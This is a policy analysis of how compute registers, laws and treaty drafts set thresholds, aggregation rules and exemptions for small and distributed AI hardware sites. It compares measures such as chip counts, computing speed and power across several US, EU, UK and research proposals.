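# Counting small and distributed compute sites: thresholds, aggregation and exemptions

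## What is counted, and why small sites raise a problem

A compute register lists the places that hold computing hardware for artificial intelligence (AI), how much hardware each place has, and who runs it. Officials and researchers are interested in these registers because developers train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips at a time, and those chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a small number of factories. Hardware is therefore easier to count than code or research.

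A register needs a rule about which sites to include. Drafters usually start with a minimum size to limit the workload. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts (MW) of power, against 10,000 to 30,000 with more than 0.1 MW. Most of these data centres hold no AI chips, but someone would have to confirm that. However, hardware that falls below the minimum at each site can add up to a large amount across many sites.

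### Chips, servers, clusters, sites and operators

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100, but it isn't always clear which chips belong in the category. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 large systems. To classify unfamiliar chips, Pilz and colleagues looked for low-precision number formats, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, fast memory and a record of having trained a notable model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, also covers hardware not designed for AI that an owner could repurpose for it.

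Chips come in servers, which also contain ordinary processors, memory and network links. Nvidia lists H100 servers with four or eight chips, while its later GB200 NVL72 has 72 chips in one unit. Counting servers would thus tell an inspector very little. Even counting chips takes some care: a "GB200" is a package of two B200 chips, so a declaration of 50,000 GB200s might mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. (According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to a public database of AI data centres, people in the industry usually mean the smaller number.)

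A cluster is a set of chips connected so that they can work on one task. A site is one physical location that houses computing hardware, from a cupboard in a university department to a campus of several buildings on adjoining land. A site may hold several clusters belonging to different firms, and a cluster can also span several sites. Pilz and colleagues counted only systems on a single contiguous campus, which suits a study of supercomputers but would split a cluster housed in two cities into two.

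The operator is the person or company that runs the hardware at a site, but several other companies may also fit that description. Epoch AI distinguishes the owner of the chips, the owner or operator of the building, and the user of the computing. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, its records list Oracle as the chips' owner and OpenAI as their user, and neither is necessarily the firm that runs the building. If a drafter writes only that "the operator must declare", each of these companies can say that another is the operator.

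### Speed and total work

FLOP is the total number of arithmetic operations done, and FLOP/s is the number a machine can do each second. The difference is like that between distance and speed. The similar abbreviations cause much confusion because proposals often use both.

A model threshold is an amount of training computation, in FLOP, above which duties attach to an AI model. A site minimum is the size at which an operator must declare a single site on its own, and a drafter may express it in FLOP/s, chips or power. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed rule, paired a threshold for models with one for clusters. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), gives the figures as 10^26 operations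 for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A cluster a tenth as fast would take just under four months. A cluster ten times as fast might never train a large model if its owner uses it to answer customers' queries.

So the amount of hardware limits how quickly someone can cross a model threshold, but doesn't determine whether they will. Scher and colleagues took this into account when they proposed to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, supervise those above 10^22, and leave chips unmonitored only in sets of up to 16 H100s or the equivalent. They calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, need 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Few people would wait two years for a model that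 would be out of date by then, but the calculation assumes that the 16 chips are not combined with other sets.

### The conversions

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed equal to that of one Nvidia H100 chip. Nvidia's product page rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. According to Nvidia's data sheet, the starred figure assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in its data. Without sparsity the speed is half as high, about 990 trillion operations per second, or 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At that rate, 10^20 FLOP/s is about 101,000 H100-equivalents. A drafter who used the starred figure would get 50,500 and accidentally halve the threshold.

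Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds for its own H100-equivalents. An H100 counts as one H100-equivalent on either scale, but other chips gain more or less speed than an H100 from the switch to 8 bits, so the two scales can give different values for them.

Converting H100-equivalents to power is less exact. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling add to that. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kilowatt (kW) each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each. A reasonable rule of thumb is therefore 1 to 1.2 kW of site power per H100-equivalent. The sizes that recur in the debate convert as follows.

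| H100-equivalents | FLOP/s (16-bit, no sparsity) | Approximate power at the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 1 to 1.2 kW |
| 16 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 to 19 kW |
| 1,000 | 9.9 × 10^17 | 1 to 1.2 MW |
| 10,000 | 9.9 × 10^18 | 10 to 12 MW |
| 101,000 | 10^20 | 101 to 121 MW |

Real sites differ from the rule in both directions. xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 H100 and H200 chips and needed about 300 MW by Pilz and colleagues' estimate, or 1.5 kW per chip. A limit in megawatts could also refer either to IT load, which is the power used by the computing equipment, or to the power used by the whole facility, including cooling and other building loads. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's data-centre hub have 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT capacity and 20.4 GW of total facility capacity, so leaving this unspecified makes a limit uncertain by about 30%.

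Newer chips need less power for the same speed. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world stock of more than 15 million H100-equivalents drawing more than 10 GW, or roughly 0.7 kW each. Pilz and colleagues found that computing per watt in leading systems rose by a factor of 1.34 each year; Scher and Thiergart use about 1.6 for chips. At those rates, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold between 24,000 and 41,000 in three years on the same electricity supply.

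### A thousand sites of twelve

Suppose a company keeps 12 H100-equivalents at each of 1,000 sites, for a total of 12,000. Each site draws 12 to 14 kW. If the law sets a minimum of 16 H100-equivalents per site, the company does not have to declare any of them, while a competitor with 12,000 in one building must declare them all.

The omission matters by the standards of the draft treaty. On the assumptions that gave two years for 16 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP, 12,000 would take about a day. That figure assumes the thousand sites could work as one machine without any loss, which is far too generous. How much slower they would be depends on the networks connecting them. For other uses, the links between sites hardly matter. A company that wants to run many copies of a finished model can put some at each site and let them work separately, so the 12,000 chips would be nearly as useful scattered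 as together.

Definitions of a small site also vary widely. Epoch AI warns that data centres under 100 MW, many of which are missing from its database, "could add up to significant levels of AI compute". A site just under 100 MW could hold several thousand times the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would exempt.

### How much omission each purpose can bear

Set against a world stock of 15 million, 12,000 H100-equivalents are 0.08%. Whether anyone should care depends on what the count is for.

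An industrial survey can be useful even if it misses many firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security placed its 2024 proposal within its regulations on surveys of the industrial base, and *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, records that the Commerce Department had already collected first responses from major developers and computing providers. Officials who want to know what an industry can do will learn most of it from the largest firms. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but they still judge the distribution broadly representative. That judgment holds only if the missing systems resemble the ones they found, and a size minimum breaks this condition because every site it leaves out is small. Universities and young firms probably own more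 than their share of small sites, so a survey with a high minimum would tend to understate their capacity even if its national total was nearly right.

The thousand sites matter little for energy planning. A grid planner needs to know the megawatts at a given point on the network, and Koopmanschap and Barten observe that even a site drawing 100 kW is one among millions of ordinary mid-size commercial customers. Utilities already meter these customers. Overlooking one 300 MW campus, however, would be a serious error. The planner also has to count non-AI computing. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that it used more than 80% of data-centre electricity, so a register of AI chips alone would have been a poor guide to demand.

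Export control is concerned with where particular chips went, so the size of a site is almost irrelevant. Even twelve smuggled chips are a violation, while a site can hold twelve thousand lawfully sold ones without breaking the rules. The useful record is the chain of sales from the factory onward. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, the data assigned 1.12 million to China without naming a company, and the rest belonged to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. A site register can help to confirm that a chip is where its buyer claims. Enforcement officers can tolerate gaps in the register for chips that anyone may own, but very few for chips whose ownership is restricted.

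Verifying an international agreement is the hardest case, because the parties have to allow for a government that hides compute on purpose. A violator would choose to use the sites that are left out of the count, so omissions can't be treated as accidents spread evenly over the small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 100,000 H100s and is split across 20 data centres with 5,000 each. They argue that a state determined to cheat could afford this even if splitting the work raised the cost by 30%. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, states that training thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. An inspector has to compare the amount of compute that could be missing with the amount a violation requires, rather than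 with the world stock. The 12,000 H100-equivalents that are negligible in a survey are 750 times the largest set that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

### Three devices

The simplest response is to lower the site minimum. At 10 H100-equivalents per site, the company in the example must declare everything, but so must every laboratory with a dozen chips. The company can still avoid declaring by spreading the same hardware over 1,334 sites, with no more than nine H100-equivalents at each. Dividing an activity to stay below a reporting threshold is called structuring, and a lower minimum makes it harder but still possible.

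An aggregation rule addresses this division by specifying when an operator must add separate sites together before comparing them with a threshold. One possible test is common control, meaning that one person or corporate group owns or directs the sites. Under that test, the company compares its total of 12,000 with the minimum of 16, so opening more cupboards does not keep it below the threshold.

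Full aggregation is awkward because a company with one large data centre would also have to list every server in every branch office. A capped exemption lets an operator leave out small items as long as their combined total does not exceed a limit. With a cap of, say, 120 H100-equivalents, a company with a thousand sites of 12 H100-equivalents each could omit ten and would have to declare the other 990. A university with two such sites could omit both. If sites under 16 H100-equivalents were exempt without a cap, an operator could lawfully keep any total off the register, whether 12,000 H100-equivalents or 120,000, by spreading it across enough small sites.

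Now suppose that a thousand unrelated owners each hold one of the same sites. The regulator cannot add the sites together on the basis of common control, every owner is well within its own cap, and the register is still short by 12,000. The regulator could add the sites together because they work on one task, if it can find out that they do. Or it could cap the exempt total for the whole country, but then no single owner would know when the cap had been reached.

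## Reading the rules that exist or have been proposed

The data-centre rules now in force in Europe and the United States measure electricity. Rules that would count AI chips or computing speed at a site exist only as drafts, apart from one US executive order that lasted just under fifteen months. A drafter can borrow definitions from several places but has little experience to draw on for a definition based on chips.

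President Biden issued that order, Executive Order 14110, in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In between, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed detailed reporting rules to carry it out. Researchers have since drafted international agreements with much lower limits. Scher and colleagues wrote theirs at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The team changed the agreement's central definition in April 2026, in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, both propose licensing hardware.

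European legislators were mainly interested in energy use, and British legislators in cyber security. Pressure on the US Congress came largely from the cost of household electricity. Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, a bill on environmental reporting, has not got beyond committee.

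| Instrument | Unit | Measure | Minimum | Linked sites | Who reports | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Cluster in one data centre | Peak operations per second | 10^20 | Never joined across data centres | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal | Cluster | Peak operations per second, without sparsity | Over 10^20 | Joined by links over 300 Gbit/s | US persons who acquire, develop or possess the cluster | Proposed September 2024; not in force |
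| MIRI draft, as amended | Set of chips or networked cluster | Computing speed or accelerator memory | Over 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB | Joined by links over 25 Gbit/s or by shared work | Participating states | Researchers' proposal |
| *A Narrow Path* | Computing hardware | Operations per second | 10^17 | Depends on what one licence covers | Licence applicant | Researchers' proposal |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Computing hardware | Operations per second | 10^18 | Depends on what one licence covers | Licence applicant | Researcher's proposal |
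| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centre | Installed IT power | 500 kW | A group of structures can be one data centre | Owner or operator | In force |
| German Energy Efficiency Act | Data centre | Rated connection power | 300 kW | A group of structures can be one data centre | Operator | Enacted 2023 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Data centre | Rated IT load | 1 MW, or 10 MW if for the operator's own use | Each data centre has its own rating | Operator | Introduced November 2025 |
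| AI Environmental Impacts Act | Facility or group of facilities | Rated capacity or peak load | Over 50 MW | Joined if adjacent "or otherwise connected" | Operator | In committee |
| BAAJA, ratepayer protection | Load from one or more data centres | Electricity demand | 20 MW | Joined by common ownership or control | Nobody; utilities must recover the costs | Law since 3 December 2026 |
| BAAJA, reporting | Electricity user or group of users | Load data | No figure given | Joined only if co-located | The users | Law since 3 December 2026 |

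The BAAJA entries follow the text that its sponsors released on 30 September 2026, and Congress may have altered the wording before it voted.

### What "transitively connected" means

Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The reports had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Until the department set its own technical conditions, this requirement applied to machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

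The words about a single data centre decide most distributed cases by themselves. Suppose a company puts 60,000 H100-equivalents in each of two data centres and joins them with the fastest fibre it can buy. Together they exceed 10^20 operations per second, at about 1.2 × 10^20, but neither does so alone. The company would have had nothing to report. (It might have had to argue about whether two buildings on one campus are one data centre or two, since the order did not define the word.)

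The Bureau's September 2024 proposal dropped the order's condition that machines be in a single data centre. It would have covered machines "transitively connected" by "data center networking" faster than 300 Gbit/s. The order had also used the phrase "transitively connected", but it made little difference when the machines had to be in one data centre. Without that condition, the phrase largely determines which machines are counted together.

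Two machines are transitively connected if a chain of links, each carrying more than 300 Gbit/s, joins them. If machine A has such a link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster. A cluster is all the machines that can be reached from a given machine through these links, which mathematicians call a connected component. The company adds up the theoretical speeds of all the machines in the cluster and compares the sum with 10^20.

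A company might have three halls in three cities, with 40,000 H100-equivalents in each. Each hall can do about 4 × 10^19 operations per second. If a 400 Gbit/s link connects the first hall to the second and another connects the second to the third, all three form one cluster with about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, and the company must report it. If the company slows the last link to 300 Gbit/s, the third hall no longer counts as part of the cluster. The first two halls then total about 7.9 × 10^19 and the third has about 4 × 10^19, so the company has nothing to report, although it owns the same chips.

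The Bureau's proposed rule would have extended the order to clusters spread over several places, but it would have dropped single-building clusters with 200 Gbit/s links, which the order covered. It also had no provision on common control, so a company could have owned ten unconnected clusters, each just below the threshold, without reporting any of them. The company with 12 H100-equivalents at each of a thousand sites would not have had to report even if it had joined them all with fast links, because 12,000 H100-equivalents reach only about 12% of the threshold of 10^20 operations per second.

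### Loose ends in the Commerce proposal

The Bureau worded the network test in two ways. In the preamble published in the Federal Register (2024), where it asked for comments, it referred to machines connected by "networking" of over 300 Gbit/s, but in the regulation itself it wrote "data center networking". A company with sites in different cities could argue that a long-distance line leased from a telephone company is not data-centre networking, and that the Bureau had therefore brought back something like the single-site limit. A drafter who wants to include distant sites should say so explicitly.

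The proposed text also does not say how to measure a connection made of several cables. If ten cables of 300 Gbit/s each connect two halls, no single cable exceeds the threshold, but together they carry 3,000 Gbit/s. The sensible reading is surely that the company must add up their capacities, but a company that preferred not to report would measure each cable separately.

The Bureau was more careful about computing speed. It specified performance without sparsity, which prevents the factor-of-two error that can come from using Nvidia's starred figures, and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. However, it did not name a number format. An H100 does roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the threshold could be about 101,000 H100s if a company treats 16-bit as the format "for AI training", or about half that if it chooses 8-bit.

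The duty to report would have fallen on any "covered U.S. person", which the Bureau defined to include citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (with their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. A US company therefore could not have avoided the rule by putting its cluster abroad. But the rule would have applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, and a customer who rents time on one does none of these in the ordinary sense. The Bureau also did not say whether the owner of the chips or the firm with custody of them should report when they are different companies, so both might have to.

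Each quarter, a person with covered activity under way or planned for the next six months would have emailed a notice to the Bureau, which would have replied with questions to answer within 30 days. Anyone who then had nothing more to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. This would have made it hard for an operator to escape the Bureau's notice by dropping below the threshold for a few months. But the topics the Bureau listed for its questions all concern AI models: their training, the protection of their weights, their test results and their safety. The list did not include the location or capacity of a cluster, even though the order had demanded both, but it was not exhaustive, so officials could still have asked about them.

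The Bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed its thresholds and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. If all 15 reported, each would spend about 330 hours on average. These numbers are modest because the threshold is too high for small sites to reach.

The proposal appears never to have become a final rule. A copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's text collected in mid-November 2024 was still marked "proposed", and two months later Trump revoked the order that had called for the rule. The Bureau had also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information about the country's industrial base. Revoking the order did not repeal that Act, so a later administration could revive the proposal without a new law from Congress.

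### The sixteen-chip definition and its amendment

The Commerce threshold is about 6,300 times as high as the one in MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in 2025, which a university department or a small company could afford.

Exceeding the threshold also has heavier consequences under the treaty draft than under the Commerce proposal. The Commerce proposal would have required a company with a large cluster to answer questions about it, but the company could have carried on. The treaty draft requires the holder to register the chips and accept monitoring. An unclear definition therefore does more harm in the treaty draft, because a holder who misreads it breaches a treaty rather than just sending answers late.

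The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips or networked cluster with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they are physically co-located, have more than 25 Gbit/s of bandwidth between machines, or are "networked to perform workloads together". A building with 17 H100s in separate, unconnected rooms is therefore a covered cluster, though it would not be under a test based on links alone. Two distant sites with a slow connection are also a covered cluster if they work on the same task.

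MIRI picked 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links inside AI clusters but faster than nearly all internet connections outside data centres. However, the threshold applies to "aggregate" bandwidth, defined as the sum of the bandwidth between distinct machines. If one simply adds up the connections, thirty offices that each have one machine and an ordinary 1 Gbit/s connection have 30 Gbit/s in total. Read literally, the definition would make them a networked cluster even if they never exchanged any data. Given its reason for choosing the figure, MIRI is very unlikely to have intended this, and a negotiator should state whether the sum is taken for each pair of sites or across the whole network.

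The opening phrase of the definition, "any set of AI chips", has a similar problem because it doesn't limit distance or ownership. All the AI chips in Belgium are a set. If the phrase has its everyday meaning, the rest of the definition is unnecessary, because every chip belongs to some set larger than 16. The drafters presumably meant chips in one place or under one holder. If so, they need to say which.

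The amendment of April 2026 was written because some violations were hard to prove. MIRI acknowledged that the original text already prohibited using small groups of chips to train a model together over a network, since they would be performing a workload together. But an inspector who found one such group could not easily show that it belonged to a larger one, and its owner could deny it. To make each group easier to catch on its own, the team added a second measure, so that a cluster is covered if either its computing capacity or its accelerator memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes (GB), or 80 GB per chip.

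This changes nothing for someone who uses H100s, since both limits allow sixteen of them. It makes a large difference for chips with more memory. Nvidia's H200 matches the H100 in computing speed but has 141 GB of memory. Up to sixteen H200s fell outside the old definition, but only up to nine fall outside the new one. If the company with a thousand sites keeps 12 H100s at each, it has 960 GB per site and stays below both limits. If it keeps 12 H200s at each, it has 1,692 GB per site and must register all one thousand, and no inspector has to show that the sites are connected.

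### The two licensing proposals

The thresholds in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* fall between those of MIRI and the Commerce Department. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence from 10^17 operations per second and prohibit anything above 10^19. *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times as high, at 10^18 and 10^20. The licensing thresholds are equivalent to about 101 and 1,010 H100s, respectively. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found thresholds in only four; the others dealt with verification methods.

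The Commerce proposal would require a report at 10^20, the same threshold at which Aguirre would have governments ban the hardware. Citing "10^20" as an accepted threshold for computing clusters is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies which of the two they mean.

When a rule has both a licensing threshold and an absolute limit, counting linked sites together can push a company over either one. Each of the sites in the running example has about 1.2 × 10^16 operations per second, far below the point at which either proposal would require a licence. Together they have 1.2 × 10^19, which would require a licence under Aguirre's scheme and exceed the absolute limit in *A Narrow Path*. The same hardware could therefore go from unregulated to prohibited, without passing through the licensing stage, depending on whether the regulator adds the sites together.

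### European and British lines

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 has a much lower minimum than any of the American measures based on power. Owners and operators of data centres must report once a year if the installed IT power is at least 500 kW. That is 400 to 500 H100-equivalents by the rule of thumb of 1 to 1.2 kW each, or somewhat more because the 500 kW excludes cooling. The EU defines a data centre as a structure or group of structures that houses computing equipment, so several buildings can count as one, but the definition does not combine a company's sites in different cities.

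The directive applies to all data centres, whether or not they hold any AI chips. An official could learn a site's electricity and water use from the returns but could not tell a bank's record-keeping from the training of a language model. In the first round of reporting, many sites that should have sent in data did not. A low minimum therefore does not guarantee a full register, and the directive's 500 kW minimum does not prove that regulators can cope with sites of that size.

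Germany set a lower threshold, 300 kW, in its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023. The German law counts the rated power of the site's electrical connection, excluding duplicate supplies kept for emergencies, while the EU counts only the power of the IT equipment. A company with sites in both Germany and France therefore has to measure both. A site with 300 kW of connected power might have 230 kW of computing equipment once cooling and other loads are subtracted, if its proportions resemble those of the large sites in Epoch AI's database. Measured by computing equipment, the German threshold would then be less than half the EU's.

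As introduced in November 2025, Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers data centres from 1 MW of rated IT load, or from 10 MW if the operator uses the data centre solely for its own business. The threshold is lower for data centres with many customers because their failure causes wider disruption. This distinction would not be useful for a compute register. A developer that trains models on 9 MW of its own hardware, perhaps 9,000 H100-equivalents, would be outside the British rule, while a 1 MW site that hosts websites for local firms would be inside it.

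The US Energy Information Administration plans a mandatory survey of data centres. A survey has an advantage over a register because statisticians can estimate the total for small sites from a sample. However, the estimate does not help anyone who needs to know where a particular site is.

### BAAJA's three definitions

BAAJA is mostly about permits for energy projects. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026 (WXXI News, *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns*, 2026), and the House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December (Contractor, *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*). Articles written before then describe it as a bill, which is out of date. Some also treat its 20 MW line as a reporting threshold. This was never right, at least for the text its sponsors released in September.

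Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a lawyers' guide to that text, finds three definitions of a data centre in it, each for a different purpose.

Section 2107(a) instructs the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, to revise its pricing policy. The section applies to a "computational load site", meaning one or more buildings at a single location that mainly contain computing infrastructure and connect to the bulk power system. There is no minimum size.

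The 20 MW threshold comes from Section 2107(b), which stops utilities from passing the extra cost of serving a "covered load" on to other electricity customers. A covered load is demand of 20 MW or more from one or more data centres, at one site or at several under common ownership or control. A project built in phases counts from the start if its owner can reasonably expect it to reach 20 MW when complete. This is the nearest thing in US law to the aggregation rule that a compute register would need, and it prevents owners from avoiding the threshold in the two obvious ways, by splitting a project across sites or into phases. However, the owner does not have to declare anything, including whether it controls other sites, which the owner knows and the utility needs to know.

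Section 2114 contains the reporting duty and does not use a common control test. It applies to a "data center entity", defined as an end-user of electricity, or a group of co-located end-users, whose primary purpose is to house computing, networking or storage equipment. Several tenants in one building who each buy their own power therefore count together, even if they are unrelated. A company's five data centres in five states would count together for the ratepayer rule because they have one owner, but separately for reporting because they are not co-located.

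The sections on ratepayers and on reporting both exclude computing equipment that is ancillary to a facility with another main purpose. For small sites, this exclusion matters more than the 20 MW threshold. At 12 to 14 kW each, a company would need about 1,400 to 1,700 cupboards to reach 20 MW. But cupboards in shops, clinics or branch offices are ancillary to those sites, and because the exclusion has no cap on the total, no number of them would make a covered load.

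The signed law may not include all of this. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that it makes data centres pay for new generation and transmission, so the cost rules remain in substance. A news report can't confirm the exact wording of a definition, so an operator near 20 MW should check the enacted text of H.R. 2347.

The effects will also take time. If the September deadlines stand, FERC has 270 days from enactment, until 30 August 2027, to revise its policy. Legal 500 calculates that the final rule could come about two and a half years after enactment, in mid-2029. The minimum that covered loads must pay applies only to those that connect on or after the date of enactment. It is less clear how this applies to an owner who already has 15 MW connected and adds 6 MW at another site, because the new site is part of a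 21 MW load that mostly predates the law.

### Bills that did not pass

The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act would come closer to a register of AI sites. Representative Don Beyer introduced it in the House as H.R. 9183 on 8 June 2026, and Senator Ed Markey introduced the Senate version, S. 4727, the next day. Each operator of an "artificial intelligence data center" would report yearly to the Environmental Protection Agency on energy, water, pollution and electronic waste, and the agency would publish most of what it received. The agency could penalize operators whose reports were more than six months late, with penalties that increased with the size of the facilities and the length of the delay.

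The definition in the Senate text, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), covers a facility or group of facilities that meets three conditions. It must be on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites", have a maximum rated capacity or total peak load above 50 MW, and house and operate infrastructure for AI.

The main problem is the phrase "otherwise connected". If fibre counts as a connection, two data centres 500 miles apart are connected, and so is nearly every data centre in the world. A court would probably interpret the phrase in light of the preceding words, "contiguous" and "adjacent", and limit it to some physical connection, such as a shared substation or a private road. But the sponsors may well have had distributed training in mind, and an operator can't tell from the text whether they did. The text doesn't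 mention bandwidth or shared work. It also doesn't mention ownership, so two rival firms' neighbouring sites could form one data centre with two operators, and the bill doesn't specify whether they would file one report or two.

The 50 MW threshold applies to the power of the whole facility. A 55 MW data centre that devotes a tenth of its space to AI therefore seems to qualify, while a 49 MW one containing only AI chips does not.

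The bill is unlikely to pass in this form. It will lapse if it isn't enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes that Democrats will then take over the House, and that Barragán, the bill's co-lead, sits on one of the two committees handling it. It also says Democrats may prefer a threshold of 100 MW, as in H.R. 9340, a bill on electricity costs that the House passed by 417 to 3 in September before Senate Democrats blocked it. Over a longer period, proposals have moved towards mandatory reporting. The 2024 version of the environmental bill had only a voluntary reporting system and no size threshold.

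Other texts from the same Congress group sites differently. The *protecting communities from data center impacts discussion draft* from Senator Markey's office covers facilities "with the same owner in the same utility area" above 50 MW. The *GRID Act Final Text* (2026) from Senator Hawley's office sets a 20 MW threshold for "a data center" and places duties on any private entity that owns, operates or maintains one, or plans to within five years. S. 4213 would require yearly energy and water reports from an operator with "one or more centers that reach 25 megawatts", according to PolicyRisk's unofficial summary, *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026*.

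Suppose a company owns and runs four AI data centres of 18 MW each, all connected by fibre. Two are on neighbouring plots, a third is across town with the same utility, and the fourth is in another state. BAAJA's ratepayer definition treats them as a single load of 72 MW, well above its threshold. Markey's discussion draft covers the three in one utility area, which total 54 MW, but not the fourth. The Environmental Impacts Act exempts the neighbouring pair, which total 36 MW, unless fibre makes sites "otherwise connected", in which case it covers all four. Hawley's 20 MW threshold seems to apply to each data centre separately, which would exempt them all. The summary of S. 4213 leaves unclear whether each centre must reach 25 MW, in which case the company has nothing to report, or whether they can reach it together, in which case it must report on all four.

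## Choosing what to measure at each site

The bills in the last example all count megawatts, which makes sense if the concern is electricity supply. A compute register is meant to track AI capacity, which can differ by a factor of twenty between two sites with the same power supply. A drafter can choose from four other measures: the number of AI chips, their peak computing speed, the "total processing performance" (TPP) used in US export controls, and accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the chips.

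| Measure | Who holds the data | What it leaves out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | Operator, from its inventory; sellers | Speed and memory of each chip | One package can count as one chip or two |
| Peak computing speed | Manufacturer, for each chip; operator, for the number of chips | Memory, networks, actual use | One chip can have ratings that differ eightfold |
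| TPP | Manufacturers and exporters | Memory, networks, actual use | Chips with equal TPP can differ twofold in 8-bit speed |
| Accelerator memory | Manufacturer, for each chip; operator, for the number of chips | Speed | The total may sit in machines that do not work together |
| IT load | Operator, from internal meters; the utility sees only the whole facility | What the equipment is | A hall of ordinary servers can look like a large AI site |

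### Counting chips

A count of chips is the easiest of these to check, because an inspector can open the racks and compare serial numbers with the operator's inventory. Malaysia plans to collect a similar figure. In November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres would have to disclose how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip) they import (The Vanguard USA, 2026, citing the national news agency Bernama). But an import figure can overstate what a site holds. Johari also said some tenants of Malaysian data centres had imported chips and later re-exported them.

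The word "chip" needs a definition. A GB200 can be counted as one chip or two, and the same confusion arises with Huawei's Ascend processors. *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms with AI hardware, describes an Ascend 910 package that contains two pieces of silicon with 64 GB of memory each. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with 384 chips of 128 GB, so the system could appear in a declaration as 384 chips or as 768.

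Software can also inflate the count. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian cluster whose operators can partition each H200 among many small users, so counting the GPUs that users see could give a higher total than counting the physical GPUs. It is safest to count physical packages, including spares. Scher and colleagues would also keep counting broken and surplus chips until the treaty body has certified their destruction, because otherwise an operator could reduce its declared total by calling hardware defective.

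Even an accurate chip count doesn't measure how fast the chips are. By Rahman's figures, Google's TPU v5e does about 197 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while each B200 in a GB200 server does about 2,250 trillion. A 16-chip reporting threshold would therefore cover a site with 16 TPU v5e chips (about 3 H100-equivalents) but exempt a site with 15 B200s (about 34 H100-equivalents).

### Number formats and sparsity

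Peak computing speed solves this problem. The operator looks up each chip's rating and multiplies it by the number of chips. But manufacturers publish several ratings for the same chip.

A chip can store a number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less data movement, so an H100 can process about twice as many per second. Sparsity doubles the chip's rated speed again.

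| H100 rating, trillion operations per second | Without sparsity | With sparsity |
|---|---|---|
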